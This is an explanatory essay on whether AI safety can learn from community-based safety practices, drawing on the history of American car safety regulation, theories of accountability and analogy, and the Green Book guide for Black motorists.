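# Community-based approaches to AI safety and the analogy with road and driver safety

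## The question and the ideas it rests on

Road safety measures all aim to keep travellers from death and injury, but they take very different forms. A seat belt protects whoever wears it. The Green Book, which Black motorists carried in the segregated United States, listed hotels that would accept them, so it protected only travellers whom other hotels turned away. An engineer can test a seat belt on a crash dummy, but no such test could establish the worth of the list, because that depends on who is travelling, through which town, and how the hoteliers there treat them.

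AI safety is research and policy meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, though people disagree about what counts as harm, and to whom. Writers on the subject often compare it with car safety, usually meaning seat belts and traffic law. In 2025 two IBM researchers, Juana Catalina Becerra Sandoval and Felicia Jing, proposed that AI safety should also learn from community-based safety, which is the tools, knowledge and habits, such as the hotel list, that people exposed to a danger use to protect one another. Their proposal raises two questions. The first is whether safety is better understood as a practice shaped by social, cultural, economic and political conditions than as a property of a system. The second is what such bottom-up practices have done to hold the makers and operators of systems accountable for them.

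The companies that build the largest AI models, known in the field as laboratories, do several things under the name of safety. They train a model towards the behaviour they intend, for instance by having people rate its answers and rewarding those that rate well. They run evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks that measure how often the model does something dangerous or unwanted. They also use red teaming, in which staff or outsiders deliberately try to make the model misbehave to find its faults. Many laboratories also put filters around the model and monitor its use after release. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list much the same practices in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for how well a model performs). They accept that good results on such tests are necessary but deny that these results establish safety. Whether they are right depends on how one defines safety.

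### Three views of what safety is

People do not yet share an understanding of what it means for the use of AI to be safe. Habli (2025) warned in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that the field is unlikely to make swift and lasting progress until they do.

The most familiar view treats safety as a property of the system, meaning the car or the AI model itself. On this view, a car is safe because of features that engineers can design, measure and certify, and an AI model is safe or unsafe in the same way. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes a version of this view from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, which defines safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes the field's concern as preventing accidents in which a system departs unexpectedly from what its designer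 intended. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, the assumption is so common among AI researchers that they rarely state it. There are good reasons for this view. A feature that works can protect people who have never heard of it, and engineers can check it before anyone gets hurt.

Systems safety, an engineering tradition whose best-known figure is Nancy Leveson, looks much more widely, at the sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives through which it works. On this view, safety emerges from how all these interact, so an accident can happen even when every part does what its makers specified. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives an example in which nothing had broken. In May 2016, a Tesla with its Autopilot feature on struck a truck crossing a Florida highway,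 and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. Federal investigators acknowledged errors by both drivers, but they also found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing its path, and that the design let a driver stop paying attention for long stretches.

Leveson writes that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, and Dobbe gives an example of each point. A face-recognition system can be very accurate and still be unsafe if someone uses it to persecute the people it identifies. Aviation weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying stays safe because crews correct them with live measurements and train for sudden changes.

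The remaining view treats safety as something people feel and do, and is partly a claim about measurement. *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (2020) takes the idea of "community safety" from research on well-being, where it means going about daily life without fear or risk of harm, and suggests that makers of self-driving cars could measure how safe people perceive the cars to be. Felt safety can differ from measured safety, the rate at which harm occurs. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes the same gap in medicine, where a patient's knee replacement goes perfectly by every clinical measure, but she misses her follow-up appointment and takes her care elsewhere.

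The other part is a claim about knowledge, and its evidence comes from workplaces. The organisation scholars Silvia Gherardi and Davide Nicolini describe safety as a competence embedded in the way people work. *Safety a collective and embedded competency*, an ethnographic study of an industrial site in the Netherlands, took up their idea. It found that the site's official system counted accident-free days and checked compliance but left managers unaware of what workers knew in practice about staying safe, so the procedures could not improve. The study shows that a safety record can look complete while leaving out the most useful information, though it covers only one site and does not show that workers' habits were always sound.

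How well a car's safety equipment works can depend on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared cars that brake automatically for pedestrians with cars that do not. In IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), the equipped cars had a 27 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes overall and a 30 per cent lower rate of pedestrian crashes with injuries. At night on roads without streetlights, there was no difference. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in those conditions, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

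Someone who sees safety as a system property will say that the brake needs to be improved. The institute itself drew this conclusion and petitioned regulators to require brakes that detect people in the dark. The request is sensible, and if manufacturers can meet it, everyone who walks on unlit roads will benefit.

A systems-safety engineer would ask about everything else on that road, including the missing lamps, the speed limit, the dark coat and the authority that decides where lamps go. Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested two of these factors in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. They drove three 2023 models at 40 kilometres an hour towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road, and varied its clothing and the street lighting. How well the brake works depends partly on clothing and lighting, so some of the remedies have nothing to do with the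 car.

Someone who sees safety as a lived practice would start with the people who walk along the road. They may know which bend is dangerous. They may also carry torches, go in pairs, or stay at home after dark. If enough of them stay at home, the crash figures will improve even though the road is no safer to use. Crash statistics alone would not reveal this, but asking the neighbours might. Still, carrying a torch does not stop a car from hitting someone, and people can feel safe on a road where pedestrians are being killed.

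The three views can all be partly right about the same road. They direct attention to different people and repairs, and the practical dispute is often about which repair to make first. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the newsletter post, similarly argues that some AI safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

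### What counts as accountability

People at risk from a system can protect one another, and they can also try to make whoever built or runs it answer for it. This is usually called "accountability", but the term is vague. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given official or agency is accountable. The five main parts of his definition are an actor, which is a person or organisation; a forum, which is a particular person or body such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist; the actor's obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum; the forum's ability to ask questions and pass judgement; and the possibility of consequences for the actor.

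The obligation can be informal, and so can the consequence; bad publicity may be enough. The consequence need not follow, but it must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. This matters for groups with no legal power, since they may be able to ask the questions while a court or regulator threatens the consequence.

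Transparency and public consultation are not enough for accountability, though they often pass for it. A car maker that posts its crash figures online is transparent, but it is accountable for them only if a specific body can question the figures and the company can face consequences for its answer. A laboratory that invites the public to comment on the rules for its next model is consulting people, which may be worth doing. But consultation comes before the decision, whereas accountability, for Bovens and also in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, comes essentially afterwards. Bovens was unsure whether citizens' panels and interest groups amount to full accountability, because they often lack any means of judging and sanctioning, and the same doubt applies to bottom-up efforts in AI.

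Another difficulty is what he calls the problem of many hands, which is that outsiders can rarely tell who inside an organisation contributed what to a decision. AI makes this worse because a system usually passes through several organisations (one trains the model, another builds a product on it, a hospital or a ministry buys the product). Systems safety traces accidents to the whole arrangement, which might make it even less obvious whom to summon. One of Leveson's own lessons is that blame is the enemy of safety, partly because people stop reporting problems when they fear that others will use the report against them. Dobbe replies that this does not justify shifting responsibility from people to "the system", and that the systems safety tradition has produced better ways of assigning it. Bovens also offers a partial solution, which is for a forum to call the organisation as a whole to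 account for the outcome without first working out which employee did what. This roughly fits the Tesla case, where the investigators' questions about the design were for the company, whatever the driver had been doing.

### What an argument from roads to AI needs

Applying a lesson from roads to AI is an argument from analogy. Such an argument starts from two things that are alike in certain respects and concludes that a further feature of one plausibly belongs to the other too. Counting likenesses is not a sound way to judge these arguments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why with an example. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but we can't conclude anything from this about where to find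 congruent line segments.

In a good analogy, the two cases share the features that produce the result. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the relations in the familiar case be causal and that there be no known essential difference between the two cases. Physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid, and by her standard the comparison became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. Her demand for a known cause is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin had no causal account when he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and correctly predicted that pointed rods would attract it. Under Paul Bartha's more recent version, there must be a clear connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the feature being inferred in the new one. There must also be some reason to think the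 same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

Even an analogy that passes may establish only that an idea deserves investigation. Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha's book on the subject, remarks that people typically use these arguments in areas they do not yet understand well enough for stronger ones, a description that fits AI. A misleading analogy may also become entrenched and lead researchers to collect the data that fit it. The seat belt and the hotel list could both have this effect in AI safety. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, objects to the comparison with products for a different reason, arguing that many proposals for regulating advanced AI ignore the technical and strategic realities of building it safely.

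Bartha's conditions apply to both the seat belt and the hotel list. A seat belt works because a body keeps moving when the car stops, and the strap restrains any wearer. An AI counterpart would need a harm that arises in much the same way for everybody and that some component can interrupt. The hotel list works through more steps. A traveller notices that a hotel has refused her, she tells others before they set out, and they drive to a different hotel. For community-based safety to carry over to AI, each of these steps needs a counterpart, which gives four features to watch.

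- Whether the harm is visible. The refused traveller knows at once. Kroll and colleagues recall a model that helped to decide which American patients should receive extra care and that used past spending as its measure of illness. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias and missed this anyway. A patient who never received the offer of extra care had even less chance of noticing.
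- How quickly it follows. After a crash, anyone at the roadside can connect the injury with its cause. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, many families sank into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. Warnings from people who discover a harm at that stage come late for everyone the system has already flagged.
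- Whether people can leave. A motorist could drive past a hostile hotel, if at the price of a longer night. The Dutch families could not take their business to another tax office. People who dislike a chatbot can close it, but a patient whom a hospital's model has scored usually never chose the model.
- Who controls the system. A driver steers, even though others designed the car and the road. The company that runs an AI model can usually change it for all its users at once, except those who run their own copy, and the users may not be able to tell. What they have learnt about its faults can then be out of date by the next morning.

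## How car safety came to mean design and law, 1900 to today

In the 1910s, most Americans would have said that safety depended on who was driving a car and how fast, rather than on its design. By custom and by law the city street was open to everybody, so people crossed where they liked and children played in the roadway. The median state speed limit for cities in 1906 was ten miles an hour. According to the historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007), judges and juries mostly sided with people on foot, and even many motorists would have agreed that a driver who went faster than the horses was responsible for the consequences.

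### The fight over the street

Traffic deaths rose with the number of cars. The Federal Highway Administration's yearly table, *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), gives 1,599 deaths for 1910 and 17,870 for 1923. About three in four people killed in city traffic were pedestrians, and half of those were under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

City people protested in public. Bereaved parents dedicated monuments to children who had died in the streets. Cities held "safety weeks", with parade floats that showed cars as demons and posters of mothers holding limp children. In 1923 the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, quoted in UVA Today, called a driver's plea of unavoidable accident "the perjury of a murderer", even if the child had darted into traffic.

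Ordinary residents asked for safer car design four decades before Congress took it up. In Cincinnati in 1923, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Supporters bought quarter-page advertisements, while opponents bought full pages warning that the ordinance "builds a wall around the city", as Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* recounts. Voters rejected it by seven to one. The industry's money surely helped, but a margin that wide suggests that plenty of people with no cars to sell disliked the idea too. Police chiefs were more supportive, with 318 in favour of governors and 161 opposed in a survey published in 1926.

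The petition frightened car makers, dealers and motoring clubs, who called themselves "motordom", into organising. They set out to change what people thought a street was for. Their main tool was the word "jaywalker", an insult that clubs and safety campaigners had been trying out since the 1910s. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people that they were jaywalking. Campaigners in San Francisco pulled pedestrians into mock outdoor courtrooms, and at a New York parade a slow Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Critics responded with "jay driver", but the term never caught on.

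The industry also took over compiling accident statistics. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented nearly all the big manufacturers, set up an accident news service. Newspapers filled in its forms after each accident, and the association decided who was to blame and sent statistics back to the papers. Before the first forms had come in, George Graham, who ran the project, announced that pedestrians were at fault in most cases. By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame 70 to 90 per cent of accidents on jaywalking. Norton searched five large newspapers and found the word in 119 articles up to the end of 1922, then in 124 during 1924 alone. The timing fits his account, though he concedes that friendly coverage in Los Angeles may have reflected what readers there already thought.

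Los Angeles found a way to get people to follow the new rules. Its 1925 ordinance confined downtown pedestrians to crosswalks. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations broadcast nightly talks about the ordinance. The police then mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, because being laughed at by bystanders was a better deterrent. A national conference on street safety made the ordinance the basis of its model traffic law in 1927–28, according to ITS International's *Walk, don't walk, actually just don't walk*.

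From the 1920s to the 1960s, American road safety followed what practitioners called the three Es: engineering (of roads and signals), education and enforcement. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, which summarises Norton's later work, lists the culprits under this approach as reckless drivers, jaywalkers and poorly designed roads, but not cars. An injured owner could sue the carmaker, but no public body regulated car design. Norton's *Four Paradigms* (2015) argues that Americans of the 1920s reacted strongly to road deaths rather than tolerating them, though later generations did not recognise their remedies as safety policy.

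In Britain, too, the public was outraged by road deaths, especially children's deaths, before Parliament passed the Road Traffic Act of 1930, according to *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021). The first Highway Code followed in 1931, and the transport minister introduced it as a code of good manners.

### Nader and the 1966 Act

American road deaths climbed from 36,285 in 1961 to 50,894 in 1966, and deaths per mile driven also rose. In 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who held no public office, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. According to Kroll and colleagues, the car industry held that crashes were isolated incidents for drivers, traffic police and road builders to deal with.

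Nader assumed that drivers will make mistakes however much anyone lectures them. In a crash, a second collision follows a fraction of a second after the first, when people's bodies hit the inside of the car, and this is usually what injures them. The manufacturer decides what they hit, and it can install a collapsible steering column, a padded dashboard and seat belts. It can therefore prevent deaths without preventing the crash. Nader argued that a company that knows these remedies and leaves them out should answer for that choice. He also attacked cars whose handling made a crash more likely, most famously the Chevrolet Corvair, and criticised the government for standards so lax that, in ABC 17 News's paraphrase, drivers had to be perfect to avoid an accident.

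General Motors helped his cause by setting private detectives on him, for which its president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September. The agency that administers it is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the law, with later amendments, works like this:

1. The agency writes standards that a test can settle. One of them limits how far the steering column may move towards the driver when a car hits a barrier at 30 miles an hour.
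2. The manufacturer certifies that its cars meet every standard that applies. It needs no approval before selling them, but the agency buys cars and tests them.
3. Owners report problems to the agency. Investigators look for a pattern in the complaints and can demand the company's records.
4. A company that finds a safety defect, or a breach of a standard, must tell the agency within five working days and then notify owners. If the company denies that there is a defect, the agency can hear its arguments and order a recall, which the company may contest in court.
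5. The company repairs the car, replaces it or refunds the owner. Congress made this free of charge in 1974, since the original Act required only a warning.

Failure to meet these duties can lead to fines. The defect rules matter because a car can meet every standard on the day of sale and still become dangerous later. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) reviews the recall of Takata's airbag inflators, which could degrade over years of heat and humidity and then explode, throwing metal at the driver.

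These rules closely match Bovens's definition of accountability, with the manufacturer as the actor and the agency as the forum, and nobody has to establish which engineer designed the faulty part. The public also has a role, because a driver's complaint can start an investigation. Drivers cannot order a recall themselves, but the agency often needs their complaints to know where to look.

### What the standards achieved

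The US road death rate fell from 5.50 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to 1.19 in 2024, according to FHWA. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10. The latest figure, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, though rates tend to be lower in the first half of a year than in the second. At the 1966 rate, about 181,000 people would have died over the miles Americans drove in 2024, instead of 39,254.

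The law did not cause all of this decline. The rate was 21.02 in 1923 and fell by nearly three quarters before the federal government set any standards under the Act. It fell by a little more than three quarters over the next 58 years, a somewhat longer period. Better roads and more practised drivers probably explain part of the earlier decline. Having fewer people on foot in the streets may also have contributed, as Norton writes that frightened pedestrians learned to limit their own use of the street.

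Better evidence comes from comparing cars that have a safety feature with cars that don't. NHTSA has done this since 1975, one feature at a time, using data on deaths in real crashes. *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) reports that the agency's 2015 review found 31 technologies that reduce deaths. Starting from the deaths that did occur, the agency then estimates how many more there would have been without those features. By this method, it estimates that vehicle technology saved 115 lives in 1960 and 27,621 in 2012. It also estimates that occupants of the average car on the road in 2012 had a 56 per cent lower risk of death than occupants of the average car of the late 1950s.

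A newer technical report by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) compares the costs and benefits of the standards from 1968 to 2019. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* puts the number of deaths prevented at more than 860,000. Collision Repair's *Half Century Study* reports benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of roughly $1 trillion.

The agency is evaluating its own work, and it has to guess how many people would have died without the technology. Manufacturers would have added some of these features anyway, since the 115 lives saved in 1960 came before any federal standard. But even if only half of the lives saved were due to the standards, they still prevented about 430,000 deaths, which very few public policies can match.

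The case for treating safety as a property of the system rests on results like these. A collapsible steering column protects drivers who are tired, drunk, badly taught or sure they won't crash. One design change reaches everyone who buys the model, new or second-hand, whereas a campaign has to persuade each new driver. A regulator can crash-test the products of a few dozen companies but cannot inspect the habits of 240 million licensed drivers. The protection also doesn't depend on belonging to a group that shares warnings, and local knowledge could not have made the steering column itself less rigid.

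Seat belts, the best-known success of vehicle design, complicate this history a little because they work only if people are willing to fasten them. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, seat belts and air bags have prevented an estimated 425,000 deaths since federal standards first required them. Cars had to have belts by 1968, but no state made people wear them until New York did in 1984, and New Hampshire still does not require adults to. Waters, Macnabb and Brown (1998), in *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*, compare the United States with Canada and trace differences in belt use to culture and politics. *Highway madness!*, a doctoral thesis on postwar traffic safety, describes working-class white men who saw compulsory safety as an attack on their freedom to decide how safe to be.

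### Whether safer cars make riskier drivers

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new safety standards had saved no lives on balance. He reasoned that because a seat belt or padded dashboard makes a crash less harmful to the driver, the driver will give up some of that protection by driving faster. Economists call this risk compensation. Peltzman used data from the years before regulation to project the death rate without it, then compared the projection with actual deaths up to 1972. Total deaths were about as high as he had projected, but with fewer deaths inside cars and more outside them.

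This is a fair objection to NHTSA's method in particular, because a study of who survives a crash can miss an increase in the number of crashes.

Later studies found a much weaker effect. Robert Crandall and John Graham reported in 1984 that drivers seemed to compensate somewhat, but that the engineering gains far outweighed the change in behaviour. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used differences in when American states adopted belt laws to study the effects of belt use. They found that higher belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant sign of the extra deaths outside the car that Peltzman's theory predicts. Belts also saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed. The most reasonable reading is that the official totals may be too high and that Peltzman's conclusion is wrong.

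He was right to ask about the people outside the car, though. *Beyond motonormative punishment* (Loader, 2026) reports that American pedestrian deaths have risen by 83 per cent since 2010, to a 40-year high. Careless driving by people who feel protected is one possible cause, but the Congressional Research Service links the rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the growing number of SUVs. A taller, heavier vehicle can do more damage even if its owner drives as before. NHTSA's 56 per cent figure covers only occupants, whose safety is what buyers care about, so a car can improve on that measure while becoming more dangerous to everyone else on the road.

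### Roads for people who make mistakes

The Safe System approach extends Nader's reasoning from the car to the whole road. Its best-known version is Vision Zero, which the Swedish parliament adopted in 1997. Planners base the speed a street should allow on the force a human body can survive. Where cars and pedestrians mix, that means about 30 kilometres an hour. Where traffic must go faster, planners separate the two or put a barrier between opposing lanes. A roundabout is a typical result, since a driver who misjudges it will probably have a slow, glancing collision, while the same mistake at a crossroads can send one car into the side of another at full speed. Road users still have to obey the rules, but if they predictably fail to, the people who design and run the roads must change something.

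The American version of the Safe System has five parts: safer roads, safer speeds, safer vehicles, safer people and better care after a crash. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, credited it with a 13 per cent fall in deaths in the first half of 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Traffic Fatalities Down in First Half of 2025* (2025). This is weak evidence, because deaths had jumped during the pandemic and were already falling, and the council did not compare places with and without the approach. The case is stronger for individual measures, such as barriers and lower speeds, where the physics is clear.

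Ian Loader, a criminologist at Oxford, argues similarly against the habit of blaming road deaths on a few bad drivers. He cites a man who spent about ten seconds clearing notifications from his phone while driving at 60 miles an hour and killed a cyclist. A jury acquitted the man of causing death by dangerous driving, but he admitted the lesser charge of careless driving and received a suspended prison sentence.

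Loader thinks that harsher punishment by the courts, which many people would favour, would repeat the mistake. When the law singles out a minority as "careless" or "dangerous", this implies that driving is safe as long as one does it responsibly. Yet most drivers break traffic law, and in his view mass injury is a regular product of filling towns with fast, heavy machines. He would spread responsibility across car makers, planners and public authorities as well as drivers, and give criminal punishment a much smaller part. His first remedy is to move journeys out of cars, followed by slower streets, redesigned junctions and limits on the growth of large vehicles. In an earlier review, *Concerning Cars* (2024), Loader points out that traffic policing in the United States intensified the control of Black Americans, a harm that death rates don't include.

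Spreading responsibility this widely could leave nobody answerable, which is the problem of many hands again. Loader still expects road users to take care in proportion to the harm they could do, but he says less about who would call a city's planners to account after a death, or what would happen to them. His evidence also suggests that some individual drivers matter. He reports that 10,056 British drivers hold valid licences despite having at least 12 penalty points, which normally leads to disqualification. Banning these drivers would be compatible with redesigning roads, and Loader asks whether judges think too much about prison and too little about driving bans.

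American policy in 2026 focuses more on bad drivers than Loader would. NHTSA is backing "vigorous, high-visibility traffic enforcement" by police across the country to find and stop dangerous drivers. The same programme pays for ambulance crews to give crash victims blood transfusions before they reach hospital, which helps victims whether or not they were at fault.

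## The Green Book: safety information by and for Black motorists, 1936–1966

Besides the risk of crashes, Black motorists in the segregated United States faced danger from the people they met whenever they stopped. Hotels turned them away, and restaurants refused them a table or sent them to the kitchen door. Filling stations usually sold them petrol but did not always let them use the toilet. The historian John Hope Franklin complained of the lack of stations between Charleston and Baltimore that treated Black customers equally.

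Travellers who could not find a bed had to sleep in the car or drive through the night, when some places were most dangerous. The National Park Service's *The Green Book* puts the number of "sundown towns", all-white communities that barred Black people after nightfall, in the thousands. Strangers were at particular risk because lynch mobs disproportionately killed people from elsewhere, as Cook, Jones and colleagues note in *The Evolution of Access to Public Accommodations in the United States* (2023). According to a family memoir in American Heritage, nearly every Black man kept a chauffeur's hat on the back seat so that he could pass for somebody's employee if the police stopped him.

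Finding a room was not much easier for Black travellers in the North. W. E. B. Du Bois wrote in 1934 that New York was the only Northern city where a Black traveller could stay at a first-class hotel. In a mid-1950s market survey of hotels and motels across the country, 94 per cent of respondents said Black guests would not be welcome.

Owning a car let Black travelers avoid segregated railway carriages, but improving the car could not make hotels admit them. Victor H. Green & Co.'s *The Negro Motorist Green Book* (1949) includes an article on that year's Ford, which had a sensible safety feature. Its inside door handles pulled up instead of down, so that nobody could open a door by accidentally pressing on one. The same edition lists 16 businesses in seven towns for all of Alabama, including one restaurant but no filling stations.

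### How the guide worked

Victor Green was a postman in Hackensack, New Jersey, and later lived in Harlem. Green said he thought of the guide in 1932, after unpleasant journeys and constant complaints from friends and neighbours, according to Braden's *Victor H. Green and "The Negro Motorist Green Book"*. He modelled it on guides for Jewish travellers, whom many holiday resorts also turned away. The first edition, in 1936, had ten pages and covered only New York City. It sold well, and by 1939 the guide had listings in almost every state.

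Other publishers had tried similar guides, including Edwin Hackley and Sarah Harrison, whose 1930 hotel guide for Black travellers lasted only a year. Green had a better way of gathering information, because Black postal workers across the country recommended businesses on their routes. From 1938 he also asked readers to suggest places he had missed, and owners could nominate their own businesses. Listings were free. Some owners also paid for advertisements, but these made up no more than 4 per cent of entries until the late 1950s. The guide's business records have not survived, so historians have reconstructed this from other sources. Their account is consistent with Cook and colleagues' finding that, among counties with similar Black populations, those with more Black postal workers had more listings.

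The federal government also helped. *Appendix For Competition and Consumer Discrimination in Public Accommodations* (Jones, Logan and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 1937 Charles McDowell, an employee of the United States Travel Bureau, passed on listings from federal sources, such as the Commerce Department's collection of Black businesses. The New York Public Library's copy of *The Negro Motorist Green Book* (1939) bears the words "prepared in cooperation with the United States travel bureau". McDowell also compiled a directory that the Interior Department published in 1939 and 1941. The Library of Congress' *A "Reliable Source" for the Assurance of Adequate Accommodations* (2018) describes the second edition as having 18 pages and covering only places to stay. The directory soon stopped. Officials were helping Black travellers find the few hotels that would take them, but the law left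 most of the others free to refuse.

In the 1949 edition, Victor H. Green & Co. acknowledged that it passed on listings as it received them. Staff checked the entries every year before printing, but there were too many to inspect, so the firm recommended none of them. Instead, it asked readers to report any place that was not up to standard and promised to remove it. It also asked them to mention the guide when they arrived, so that owners would know where their customers came from. The weakness of relying on readers was that somebody had to have a bad experience before a bad entry was removed. The economists who later digitised the guides also found misspelt street names, duplicate entries and rural businesses listed under only roughly the right town.

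The guide listed places that would welcome a traveller but had no section on towns to avoid, and its listings were incomplete. The firm could not find enough agents to report businesses, and it knew that it had missed thousands of good ones as a result. Some owners preferred not to be listed. When Green looked for listings in North Dakota, a resident of Dickinson replied that several businesses were glad to serve Black customers but did not want to advertise for them because some of their regular customers were prejudiced. A reader therefore could not tell whether a town without an entry was hostile, friendly but discreet, or simply unknown to Green.

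People bought the guide by mail order, from businesses and at Esso filling stations. The Esso connection came through James A. Jackson, a Black marketing executive at the oil company. Esso welcomed Black motorists at nearly all its stations and let Black men run some of them, so it had commercial reasons to help. Jones, Logan and colleagues, in *Black-Friendly businesses in cities during the Civil Rights Era* (2024), counted the entries in 20 editions, including these:

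| Edition | Price | Towns and cities | Businesses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | $0.25 | 234 | 1,006 |
| 1941 | $0.25 | 455 | 1,959 |
| 1947 | $0.75 | 519 | 3,470 |
| 1950 | $1.00 | 593 | 4,034 |
| 1955 | $1.25 | 611 | 3,590 |
| 1956 | $1.00 | 521 | 1,662 |
| 1963 | $1.95 | 629 | 2,164 |

An editorial decision probably caused most of the sudden fall in 1956. The National Park Service reports that the guide stopped listing filling stations, hair salons, tailors and most other businesses that year and focused on lodging and restaurants.

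The number of people who used the Green Book is less certain. The Park Service gives a circulation of more than 2 million by 1962, whereas the University of Virginia says the print run peaked at 20,000 in 1948. Even at 20,000 copies per edition, the total over 30 years would have been about half a million at most. The larger figure therefore looks doubtful, although families surely shared copies.

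### Why the market did not open the hotels

Cook and colleagues used the guides to measure how many businesses treated Black customers equally. They typed in every entry from 21 editions by hand because text-recognition software could not read the irregular layout. They traced each business from one edition to the next, using matching software and their own judgement where a name or address had changed. They took the total number of hotels, restaurants and filling stations in each county from the government's business censuses of 1935 and 1948, and estimated the totals for other years. They then divided the number of listed businesses by the total to get the share that was open to Black customers on equal terms.

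This share was below 5 per cent in all three trades. The true figure was probably a little higher because the guide missed some welcoming businesses, but the hotel survey's 94 per cent refusal rate suggests that it was not much higher. In 1955 about 84 per cent of counties had no listings.

Most of the listings were outside the South. The South had more than any other single region, but the fewest per Black resident. Cook and colleagues compared states by the number of racial laws each had passed by 1949. Allowing for the size of the Black population, they found about 1.3 fewer listings for every additional discriminatory law and about 2.5 more for every additional law against discrimination. More listings therefore probably meant that travellers had more places to go, not that they were in more danger and needed more help. Northern travellers still wanted the guide, which suggests that they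 could not take equal service for granted either.

The owners in Dickinson blamed their customers, and this explanation can be tested. If a restaurant excludes Black people because it fears losing white customers, it should become more willing to serve them when there are fewer white customers to lose. A simple comparison of counties would not settle the matter, since Black families may have moved to places that already treated them better. Cook and colleagues needed something that reduced the white population for reasons unrelated to how local hotels behaved, and they used deaths in the Second World War. Their basic equation, for each county and year, is:

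listings = county effect + year effect + β × white war deaths × (1 after the war, 0 before)

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the year effect accounts for changes across the whole country. Both listings and deaths are on a roughly logarithmic scale, so β is the percentage change in listings associated with 1 per cent more deaths. The estimate was 0.065, so a county with 10 per cent more white war deaths had about 0.65 per cent more listed businesses after the war, or less than one extra business for a county with 100.

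There is good evidence that this effect is real, though tiny. Before the war, listings had not been growing faster in the counties that later lost more men. The effect was largest for restaurants and bars, which depend on local customers. It was close to zero for tourist homes, which were private houses that let rooms almost entirely to Black guests, so the number of white people nearby should hardly have mattered. Other versions of the calculation gave figures between about 0.2 and 0.9 per cent.

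Customers' prejudice influenced owners, but changes in the customer base were far too small to open the market to Black customers. The economists extrapolate that the United States would have had to fight several world wars before even a quarter of businesses in an area served everyone equally. They conclude that full access required federal law.

The figures leave open whether something other than the law could have worked. Cook and colleagues accept that the number of welcoming businesses might have begun to grow faster even without the law. War deaths are also weak evidence of what sit-ins and boycotts could achieve. But a law could succeed where competition had failed, because an owner who desegregated alone risked losing white customers to the segregated restaurant across the street. Once the law applied to both restaurants, those customers could no longer switch to a segregated one.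 Econofact reports that the economic historian Gavin Wright found that retail sales in the South rose substantially after the ban, contrary to what owners had feared.

Until then, even Black travellers who found a room paid extra for it. In *Competition and Consumer Discrimination*, Jones, Logan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 25,000 prices and found that businesses open to Black customers, which had fewer competitors, charged more than segregated ones in the same local market.

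### Coping with the danger and removing it

The Green Book, which Becerra Sandoval and Jing offer as an example for AI safety, helped Black motorists cope with a danger it could not remove. A traveller who planned her stops with it was less likely to be turned away or to be in a hostile town at night. This almost certainly made journeys safer, though there is no count of the assaults or nights in the car that it prevented. The evidence comes from users such as Dino Thompson, from Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, who told the Park Service that other guides described the steak and the beds, while this one listed where you would be safe.

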